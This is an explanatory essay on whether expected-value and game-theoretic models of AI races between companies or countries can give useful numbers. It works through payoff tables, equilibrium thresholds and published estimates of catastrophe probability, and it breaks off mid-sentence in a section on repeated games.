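# Whether expected-value models of AI races can give useful numbers

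## Expected-value models of AI races

An AI race is a competition between companies, or between countries, to be the first to build very capable AI systems. Going faster improves a competitor's chance of winning but leaves less time to make the systems safe. An expected-value model of a race quantifies this trade-off. The modeller lists the ways the race could end, gives each ending a probability and a value, and works out which action is worth most on average, or which actions the rivals will settle on.

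The problem with these models is their inputs. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often one happens, and no market price for losing control of a technology, so a modeller has to supply figures without them. Critics think the results are therefore guesses presented as arithmetic, while defenders reply that people who argue in words are also guessing, but less openly. Both can be right about different results from the same model, because people want different things from it.

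### The parts of a model

A player is anyone in the model who makes a choice, such as a company, a government, or sometimes humanity treated as a single chooser. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do in every situation it might meet. In the simplest models, a strategy is a single choice, such as whether to race or pause. An outcome is how things end after every player has acted and any chance events have happened. Each outcome has a probability, which usually depends on the strategies, and a utility for each player, which is a number for how good that player considers the outcome. Utilities must show how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. A parameter is any input that the modeller must set, including the probabilities, the utilities, the number of competitors and the speed of safety research.

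The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. For an action a with possible outcomes o:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Suppose a company has finished a new system and must choose between releasing it now and waiting until it has done more safety work. Releasing now gains 10 if the system proves safe and loses 100 if it causes a disaster. Waiting gains only 6, since part of the market will have gone, but it cuts the risk of the same loss to 1%. If the company puts the risk of releasing now at 10%, the sums are:

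Release: 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 100 = −1

Wait: 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 100 = 4.94

So the company should wait. But if the risk is 2%, releasing is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8, which is better than waiting. At a risk of p, releasing is worth 10 − 110p. This falls to 4.94, about the value of waiting, when p is 0.046, so the better choice switches from releasing to waiting at a risk of about 4.6%.

### One decision-maker or several

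The company in this example is the only decision-maker, and its competitors' actions enter the calculation as a fixed probability or a fixed gain. This treatment suits some questions about AI development, because they can be answered without a theory of how rivals behave. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), for example, compares pausing early with pausing late along a given path of development. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of the path, but stronger models may make later safety research more productive.

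Fixed inputs mislead when rivals react to each other, as they often do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they were less able to learn from American models and reuse methods that American labs have already proven. If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China as well, and a model that held China's speed constant would overstate how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down.

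A game is a model with two or more players in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. To turn the release example into a game, add a second company in the same position. Let a disaster at either company ruin both, at a cost of 100 each, and let the chances of the two disasters be independent. A company that waits while its rival releases loses the market and gains nothing. With a release risk of 8%, the expected utilities for the first company are:

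| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 3.89 | −8.92 |
| **Release** | 0.19 | −6.90 |

Each company does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or releasing. Mutual waiting and mutual release are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing its strategy alone. Both companies much prefer the equilibrium where they wait, but if both are releasing, neither can reach it by itself.

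Whatever its rival does, a company does better to release if the risk is below 4.6% and to wait if it is above 10%. A company should therefore accept a risk of up to 10% if its rival is sure to release, but only up to 4.6% if it has no rival, even though its system is no safer in the first case. An equilibrium predicts what rivals will do if each responds well to the others, and the result can be bad for all of them.

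*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model of this kind. Any number of teams compete. Each has a randomly drawn level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. A team gets utility 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. If a team cuts its safety a little, it slightly raises both its chance of winning and the risk of disaster if it does win. In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own safety level.

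In a later model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel and colleagues, 2026), two players each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Loss of control has a cost C, which may be larger than 1. The paper assumes that a player who races and wins avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85. Even a complete defeat is better than loss of control in this model, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. This difference comes entirely from how the modellers set the utilities, and it considerably affects how much risk a player will take to avoid coming second.

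In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed of development at every moment instead of making a single choice, while safety advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves, with the leader stopping to let safety or its rival catch up. As in the two-company example, racing is an equilibrium at low risk but pacing is not, both are at intermediate risk, and only pacing is at high risk.

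### Five things a model can supply

A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is, such as a 15.4% chance of disaster if both companies in the table release. It is useful if it is accurate, and forecasters normally check accuracy by comparing their probabilities with how often the events happened. They cannot do this for a catastrophe that could happen only once, so the forecast's credibility depends on the support for its inputs.

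The figures in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) could easily be mistaken for forecasts. The paper models the "takeoff period" between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, and a common rule on how much computing power they put into research would extend it to 69 months. Gan took the 18 months, and a 75% probability of catastrophe during the period at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The paper describes its numbers as a scenario, and a reader who doubts that scenario has no reason to expect 69 months.

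A recommendation names the best strategy given the inputs, and it can be right even when the forecast is badly wrong. If a company estimates its release risk at 10% and the true risk is 30%, it should wait at either value. A recommendation is useful if following it leads to better choices than the player would otherwise have made, and that depends on how large the mistakes are as well as how often they happen. If the true risk is 5%, a company that releases by mistake gets 4.5 instead of the 4.94 it would have got by waiting, a small loss. But if the company believes the risk is 2% and it is really 20%, releasing is worth −12.

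In a game, a recommendation also depends on what the other side is likely to do. At the 8% risk in the table, a company should wait if it thinks its rival has more than about a 35% chance of waiting too, and release otherwise. The model cannot provide the rival's chance of waiting unless it includes some account of which equilibrium the players will reach.

A modeller finds a threshold by leaving one input open and solving for the value at which the best strategy, or the type of game, changes. The company then only has to judge whether its risk is above or below 4.6%, which is useful when people can do that more confidently than they can give a figure. Every other input still has to be at least nearly right. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 1.4%, and a company that accepted a 3% risk because it was below the threshold is now above it. Fudenberg and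 Koh's boundaries between racing and pacing are thresholds of this sort, and they depend on the speed of safety progress and the firms' profits.

Sometimes it is enough to know the direction of an effect, meaning whether raising an input raises or lowers a result. In the release example, if releasing is riskier than waiting, a larger loss always strengthens the case for waiting, whether the loss is 100 or 100,000. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress, a higher risk of disaster, and firms that give more weight to future profits each make pacing easier to sustain as an equilibrium and racing harder to sustain. A direction is useful if it holds for every value of the other inputs that a reasonable person might propose. But it doesn't give the size of the effect, so it cannot show that a policy's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues call their simple model "enough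 to gain useful insights", and the insights they then list are directions, such as that more enmity between teams means more danger.

Finally, an expected-value model produces a list of the assumptions behind its conclusion, because the modeller has to specify them to do the calculation. Gan gives this list as a table that separates targets taken from the scenario, plain assumptions, and inputs fitted to make the model hit a target. The table shows, for instance, that Gan set the share of computing power that racing labs put into research at 50%, then adjusted how strongly the contest rewards speed until the labs chose that share. The list for the release example is short: there are only two options, a disaster is equally bad whenever it happens, and waiting lowers the risk to exactly 1%.

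A list like this is useful when it lets two people who disagree find the specific item they disagree about. Verbal arguments make that harder. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) traces the claim that "if we don't build it, then they will" through the public debate. That claim does not specify how likely "they" are to build it or how much worse that would be.

### The dispute over pacing in 2026

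In the second half of 2026, the leading AI companies argued publicly about whether to slow down. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), agreeing that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone and asking the US government to support the tools needed to control the pace. The AI Futures Project went further and proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 through a verified slowdown by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* reported. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came out for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

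By the end of November the proposals had become specific. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recalled a pause in September "at a real competitive cost", and complained that the company was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs kept to comparable standards. A company in that position cannot tell which column of the table above it is in.

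All of these proposals depend on how much risk a month of delay removes, how much of a lead it gives away, and how rivals would respond. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers do. This is a good reason to distrust a single figure for the chance of catastrophe, but a weaker objection to race models, since in most of them, from 2013 onwards, the risk depends on the players' choices.

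Amodei's strategy also depends on an estimate. Anthropic builds at the frontier to set a standard that others will copy, and Amodei believes that with the right choices the remaining risks can be very small. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standard "woefully inadequate" and concludes that racing to set it is not worthwhile. They disagree mainly about one input, the risk that remains after a careful company has done its best. A race model could be used to calculate how high that risk would have to be before the strategy stopped being worthwhile, but not how high the risk actually is.

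## The probabilities and utilities a model needs

The company deciding whether to release its system needed two probabilities and three utilities. A model of a race needs more numbers, because each rival's choice changes the odds for the others. It also needs an assumption about what the rivals believe.

### Outcomes and their probabilities

The modeller first lists the possible outcomes. The list must cover every way the race could end, or the expected utility will omit some endings, and the outcomes must not overlap, or it will count some endings twice.

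Both conditions are easy to break. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has three outcomes for each country: a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe. In its equations one of the two countries always gets to superintelligence, even if both pause, so the outcomes leave out a future in which nobody builds it. The model has an input for doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but raising it only moves each country's chance of winning closer to 50%. Outcomes can also overlap. For instance, if a country wins the race and loses control of its system a year later, that is both a win and a catastrophe unless the modeller sets a rule for such cases.

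Each combination of strategies needs its own probabilities. Two players who can each race or pause make four combinations. If there are three outcomes, each combination has three probabilities, but they must add to 1, so the modeller chooses only two. The model therefore has 8 free probabilities. If each player can also slow down without stopping, there are nine combinations and 18 free probabilities. In general, a model with n players, s strategies per player and k outcomes has sⁿ × (k − 1) free probabilities. With three companies, three strategies each and four outcomes (a win for each company, or a catastrophe), it has 81.

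Nobody has evidence for 81 separate probabilities, so modellers try to use fewer. Many assume symmetry, meaning that the players are interchangeable. If both players race, or both pause, each has the same chance of winning, and the modeller sets only the chance of catastrophe. If one races and the other pauses, it doesn't matter which is racing, so one pair of numbers covers both cases. The 8 free probabilities become 4, and the 18 become 9. Gan assumes three identical labs for this reason. Symmetry is a fair approximation for companies that are nearly level, but a symmetric model can't be used to study whether the country in front has more reason to pause than the country behind.

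A contest function reduces the count further. It is a formula that turns the players' strengths or efforts into their chances of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, if both countries choose the same strategy, the frontrunner's chance depends only on its lead, Δ, and the amount of technological uncertainty, σ:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^((1 − s)/σ), where s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe. If s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, so a country that was level with its rival has an 82% chance of winning instead of 50%. The model calculates all 8 probabilities from three numbers, Δ, σ and s.

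Because s determines both how dangerous racing is and how much of an advantage it gives, the model can't change one without changing the other. Raising the risk of racing from 15% to 30% also raises the lone racer's chance of winning from 82% to 95%, though nothing about AI requires danger and speed to increase together in this way.

### Utilities and the standard gamble

The outcomes also need cardinal utilities, since an average of mere rankings has no meaning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) how to get such utilities from a person's choices between gambles. In its modern form, their theorem has four conditions:

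- The person can compare any two gambles.
- A person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If B is better than C and worse than A, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Mixing the same chance of some other outcome into both A and B does not change which of them the person prefers.

Anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, and the choices determine the utilities, apart from the zero and the unit.

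The condition about a gamble as good as B gives a way to measure utilities, called the standard gamble. Suppose a government thinks a safe victory is the best outcome, with a utility of 1, and a catastrophe the worst, with a utility of 0. To find the utility of a safe defeat, an adviser offers the government a choice between a safe defeat for certain and a gamble that gives victory with probability p and catastrophe otherwise. If the government would take the gamble at p = 0.8, refuse it at 0.6, and be indifferent at 0.7, then a safe defeat has a utility of 0.7. If the adviser then replaces the defeat with a joint pause and the government is indifferent at 0.9, the joint pause has a utility of 0.9.

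These answers settle other choices. If both sides race, and the government expects a 15% chance of catastrophe and otherwise an even chance of winning or losing, then racing is worth

0.425 × 1 + 0.425 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.7225

This is less than the joint pause's 0.9, so the government should prefer the pause. The pause is still better if every utility is multiplied by 200 and reduced by 100, which makes victory 100, catastrophe −100, the joint pause 80 and racing 44.5. On either scale, the step from the pause to victory is half as large as the step from defeat to the pause. Because each player's scale is arbitrary, adding one player's utility to another's requires a further assumption about whose welfare counts and how much.

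The theorem describes a single chooser with consistent preferences, and a government may not be one. A cabinet might have three equal factions choosing between racing, pausing and signing a treaty. One faction ranks them race, treaty, pause. Another prefers treaty, pause, race, and the last prefers pause, race, treaty. Two factions out of three prefer racing to the treaty, two prefer the treaty to pausing, and two prefer pausing to racing. Each faction's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, which no set of utilities can represent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges the related difficulty that a ruling party is also competing to stay in power, and that the next election may favour decisions that are bad for the country in the long run.

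A lab's utility looks easier to specify, because a company has profits. Gan counts only each lab's own commercial stake, which a catastrophe destroys, and leaves out everyone else's losses. In that model a catastrophe is no worse for a lab than bankruptcy. This may be roughly right or much too cynical as a prediction of how companies behave, but hardly anyone would accept it as an account of what their directors ought to want. A modeller therefore has to be clear about which is meant, particularly since nobody has tested the lab's preferences by offering it gambles, and the modeller is choosing on its behalf.

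### What the players believe

Finally, a model needs an assumption about what each player believes and what each knows about the other's beliefs. The simplest is that both players have the same correct figures and both know this. Without this assumption, a race can start because of a misunderstanding.

The two companies in the earlier table do best to match each other at a release risk of 8%, but always release if the risk is below 4.6%. Suppose both correctly believe the risk is 8%, but each mistakenly thinks the other puts it at 3%. Each then expects the other to release, so both release and get −6.90 each, when both could have had 3.89.

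A model can allow for rivals' differing beliefs, but then it needs a probability for every belief that each rival might hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* avoids these extra inputs by treating the harm from losing control as one objective quantity, and leaves differing beliefs to future work. Yet it also argues that states act on the harm as they perceive it, and the United States and China could easily perceive it differently.

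### An agreement modelled with three inputs

A small model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) shows how far these simplifications can go. The paper discusses a proposed security processor for AI chips that would let outsiders verify how a chip has been used and restrict its future use. In the model, two rival blocs have agreed to limit AI development and rely on such chips to check each other. Each bloc can keep the agreement or secretly break it. If either bloc detects a violation by the other, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race follows.

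Keeping the agreement has a fixed utility of 1, and losing the race has a utility of 0, the same as a catastrophe. Three inputs remain:

- U(W) is the utility of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides, which includes loss of control, war between the blocs and catastrophic misuse.
- P(W | D) is the probability that the bloc which breaks the agreement first goes on to win the race.

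Neither bloc gains by cheating as long as

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the probability of catastrophe is 10%. Multiplying 1.5 by the 0.9 chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 1.35, so the agreement holds if the first bloc to cheat has less than a 1/1.35, or 74%, chance of winning. If the chips reveal cheating quickly, that chance stays close to 50%, cheating is worth about 0.68, and both blocs do better to keep the agreement. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%, so the agreement is likely to hold only if cheating is detected quickly.

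When P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), cheating has a lower expected utility than keeping the agreement, even for a bloc that is certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W).) If winning has a utility of 1.5, the threshold is one third. In the standard gamble, a bloc with this utility would give up a safe agreement for a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 70% chance of victory. Few people would guess that a utility of 1.5 implies accepting so much risk. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable compromise. They reason that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 for a state mostly content with what it has. Someone who thinks a government would accept at most a 5% chance of catastrophe for a 95% chance of victory should set U(W) at about 1.05.

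Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe implies, even more strangely, that a bloc facing certain defeat would accept a 99% chance of catastrophe for a 1% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie recognise that states would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this would make cheating more tempting in some cases. If defeat is worth 0.5 and the other inputs in their example stay the same, the agreement holds only if the first cheater's chance of winning is below 61%, rather than 74%.

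Aarne and Petrie base their 10% for P(doom) on a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this figure because the respondents allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate, and probably didn't count lesser disasters such as a great-power war over AI. They also argue that countries probably wouldn't be negotiating if they thought the risk was very low. These are good reasons for choosing a figure above 5%, but not for choosing 10% over 20%.

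### Where catastrophe probabilities come from

The survey they used, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gathered predictions from 2,778 researchers. One version of its question about catastrophe asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A modeller who uses the mean instead of the median therefore more than triples the probability in the model, based on the same answers.

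AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, repeated it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the middle half of the answers lay between 1% and 25%. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and employees of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

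The estimates depend a good deal on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median of around 50% among the audience of a talk at Harvard, who answered an adapted version of the question before the talk started. The estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In the December 2024 survey, the date by which researchers gave even odds was 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

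For a race model, the survey question's most serious defect is that it isn't conditional on a race happening. A researcher who thinks a race would be deadly, but expects governments to prevent one, should give a low answer. A race model needs that researcher's estimate of what would happen if governments failed to prevent it.

Forecasting panels come closer to supplying this. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from AI experts and people with good forecasting records, asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These are still not quite the probabilities a race model needs, because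 progress could be rapid without a race or slow despite one.

The panel's definition also differs from the survey's in excluding a permanent AI takeover that left nearly everyone alive and including a disaster that killed a billion people but from which humanity recovered. Experts give much higher probabilities when the definition includes less severe harms. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing harm on the scale of a million deaths or a $100 billion loss within five years.

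Individual researchers choose their own definitions, conditions and periods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei puts the chance of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. His estimate has no date, and it is unclear whether it includes disasters from which people recover. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects more recent estimates of extinction risk from Evan Hubinger (Anthropic's head of alignment), Geoffrey Irving (formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI) and Marcus Williams (OpenAI). The table lists these estimates alongside those from the survey and the panel, and two figures from the worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

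| Source | What counts | Condition | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, December 2024 (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | None | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (median expert) | AI kills over 10% of people | Slow progress to 2030 | To 2100 | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute (median expert) | AI kills over 10% of people | Rapid progress to 2030 | To 2100 | 10% |
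| Hubinger | Extinction | None stated | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None stated | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 3 years | 70% |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | Full-speed takeoff | 18 months | 75% |
| AI Futures Project | Irreversible AI takeover | Regulators cap each company's risk | Takeoff | About 40% |

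At a constant rate, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Converting the figures this way is of limited help, because few people who worry about AI think the danger is constant. Gan, for example, puts three quarters of the cumulative danger of an 18-month takeoff in its last three months. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". But he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

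### Why one model uses 15% and another 75%

The 15% in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is based on surveys. The paper cites medians of around 5% for extinction, a finding that 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and an older survey with a combined 31% for bad and extremely bad outcomes. The 15% falls within the range of these figures but isn't calculated from them. Gan borrowed the 75% from the AI Futures Project, which offered it only "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain about how fast a takeoff would be and how hard it is to make AI safe.

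Much of the gap could come from conditioning on a full-speed takeoff. Someone might believe that such a takeoff has a 20% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that nothing else about AI is dangerous. That person would answer the survey question with 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%.

The 15% covers a broad class of disasters, including the irreversible breakdown of global institutions, with no end date. The 75% covers only an AI takeover within 18 months, so adjusting for definition and period would not narrow the gap. Definition matters more when comparing the 75% with the panel's 10%, because a takeover would not necessarily kill a tenth of humanity.

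The models, however, use both numbers as the probability of catastrophe if the players race. The 15% in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* comes from a survey question that did not assume a race or any other condition, so it is probably too low even as a summary of what the surveyed researchers believe about racing. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with winning worth 1.5, cheating is worthwhile for a bloc with more than a 78% chance of winning if the probability of catastrophe is 15%, and never worthwhile if it is 75%.

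Some of the gap is real disagreement. The panel's rapid scenario includes AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, and its median expert still puts the risk of mass death this century at 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is far more pessimistic. He gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the United States and China carry out his group's plan for a verified slowdown, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a July 2026 interview. That is as high as the probability *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses for a race.

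## What follows from ranking the outcomes

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ so widely that a modeller might prefer to do without one. When two players each choose between racing and pausing, a modeller can identify the type of game from how each player ranks the outcomes, but the rankings often aren't enough to show what a player should do.

### What a ranking settles

Each player faces four outcomes: both pause, both race, it races alone, or it pauses alone. To find its best strategy, the player compares pausing with racing, first for a rival that pauses and then for a rival that races. A strategy that is better in both cases is dominant. The player only has to know which outcome it prefers in each case, not by how much.

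Suppose both players think that pausing alone is the worst outcome and mutual racing the next worst. The game then depends on how they rank the other two:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Best** | Race alone | Both pause |
| **Second** | Both pause | Race alone |
| **Third** | Both race | Both race |
| **Worst** | Pause alone | Pause alone |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is dominant and mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer a mutual pause. The stag hunt, like the two companies' game at an 8% release risk, has two pure equilibria (ones in which nobody chooses at random), where either both pause or both race. It is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

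In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating on a rival that complies, so a treaty needs penalties. In a stag hunt, a side that is sure its rival will comply has no reason to cheat, so a treaty mainly has to give both sides that assurance, for example through inspections.

Ranking is easy when the results are certain. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* gives the example of two countries deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building them costs 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from the other. A country therefore gets 1 if only it arms, 0 if neither does, −1 if both do and −2 if only the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The same is true for any amount taken that is greater than the cost of building, so nobody has to estimate the amount.

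### Racing alone is a gamble

A country that races alone to superintelligence might win, or it might lose control of what it builds. Most people would rank victory above a mutual pause and catastrophe below it. But that ranking isn't enough to determine whether racing alone is better than a pause, which also depends on the odds of victory and catastrophe and on how good or bad each would be.

The post calculates where it goes. If neither country builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one builds it and keeps control, the winner gains W and the other country loses W. If the winner loses control, both countries lose D. This happens with probability q, whether one country is building or two. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The expected utilities for each country are:

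Both pause: 0

Build alone: (1 − q)W − qD

Both build: −qD

Pause alone: −(1 − q)W − qD

Mutual building is always worse than a mutual pause, and it is better than pausing alone by (1 − q)W. The game therefore depends only on whether building alone is worth more than 0, which it is when (1 − q)W is greater than qD. Rearranging gives the threshold:

q = W / (W + D)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this catastrophe probability and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W, and 1% if D is 99 times W.

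*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses this result to answer a tweet by Hunter Ash, who thinks an agreement can't work unless the probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. The post considers it conservative to assume that catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and points out that Elon Musk, like Amodei, has put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. One reader objected that victory could be at least as good as catastrophe is bad, because the winner could use all the resources within reach, on Earth and beyond, to pursue its own values. The reader added that a leader might personally hope that fast progress would save them from dying of old age.

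No measurement could settle this argument about the ratio, because the ratio is the standard gamble in another form. Saying that catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good means that a country would accept up to a 10% chance of catastrophe for a 90% chance of victory if the alternative were nobody building superintelligence. Applying the formula only means comparing the risk the country would accept with the risk it expects.

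The derivation does establish something less obvious, which is that the loss from being defeated has no effect on the threshold. Neither does each country's chance of winning if both build. The post concludes that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. (The size of a defeat can matter at very low risks. If victory is worth 1, defeat costs only 0.5 and catastrophe costs 9, both countries prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause when q is below 2.7%.)

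### The same ranking can call for different choices

Let W be 1 and D be 9, so that the threshold is 10%. Catastrophe probabilities of 20% and 12% both make the game a stag hunt, with the outcomes in the same order:

| Catastrophe probability | Both pause | Build alone | Both build | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 |
| **12%** | 0 | −0.20 | −1.08 | −1.96 |

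As in the two companies' game, a country's best choice depends on r, the probability it gives to its rival pausing. If the rival pauses, pausing is better than building by qD − (1 − q)W. If the rival builds, building is better than pausing by (1 − q)W. Weighting these by r and 1 − r shows that the country should pause when

r ≥ (1 − q)W / (qD)

At a 20% risk, this threshold is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. At a 12% risk, it is 0.88/1.08, or 81%. A country that thinks its rival is 60% likely to pause should therefore pause at the 20% risk and build at the 12% risk, although it ranks the outcomes identically in both cases.

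When the risk is exactly 10%, r must be 100%. The post's claim that an agreement is feasible once the risk passes 10% therefore means only that the countries would keep an agreement they trusted completely. A country that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets r at 50%, should pause only if the risk is above 18%.

If the risk is 20% and the loss from defeat rises from 1 to 3, the country should pause only if its rival is at least 62% likely to pause too, up from 44%. Ash's fear of losing is therefore a reason to demand more assurance before pausing, even though it doesn't change the type of game.

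### RAND's model

In the post, the cautious choice is not to build superintelligence at all. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American policy research organisation RAND, instead assumes that somebody will certainly build AGI, meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks of economic or military importance. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, which is normally smaller.

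If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

When its rival stays at the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its chance of getting A instead of B from 0.5 to 1 − x. This is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. When its rival is already accelerating, the country gains the same amount by accelerating too, and pays nothing extra because it is paying c already. Accelerating is therefore always the best reply to acceleration, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

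(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When c is larger than the left-hand side, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. Before the shared cost, accelerating alone gains a country 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. With a shared cost of 1, accelerating alone is worth 7, mutual baseline development 6, mutual acceleration 5, and keeping to the baseline while the rival accelerates 3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 3, mutual baseline development is still worth 6, but accelerating alone falls to 5, mutual acceleration to 3, and keeping to the baseline while the rival accelerates to 1. The game is now a stag hunt, and a country should keep to the baseline if its rival is at least 67% likely to do the same.

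Unlike the post's model, this one includes how much accelerating improves a country's chance of being first. If that chance rises only from 50% to 55%, the gain falls from 2 to 0.4, and even a shared loss of 1 makes the game a stag hunt. A race advocate therefore has to show both that winning matters and that moving faster would greatly improve a country's chance of winning.

The cost c combines a probability with a loss, so a cost of 3 could be a 10% chance of losing 30 or a 1% chance of losing 300. Abraham and colleagues describe the model as "mathematically neutral", and the inequality does allow either game, but the title of their report names only one. Justifying that choice for the real United States and China would require at least a rough comparison of the two sides of the inequality.

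### Many rounds instead of one

Countries can change pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with repeated rounds. In each round, there is a fixed probability p that AGI does not arrive. If it doesn't, the countries receive an interim return on their progress and play again. If it does, they receive the payoffs from the one-shot model and the game ends.

If each country has to keep the pace it starts with, mutual baseline development is an equilibrium when

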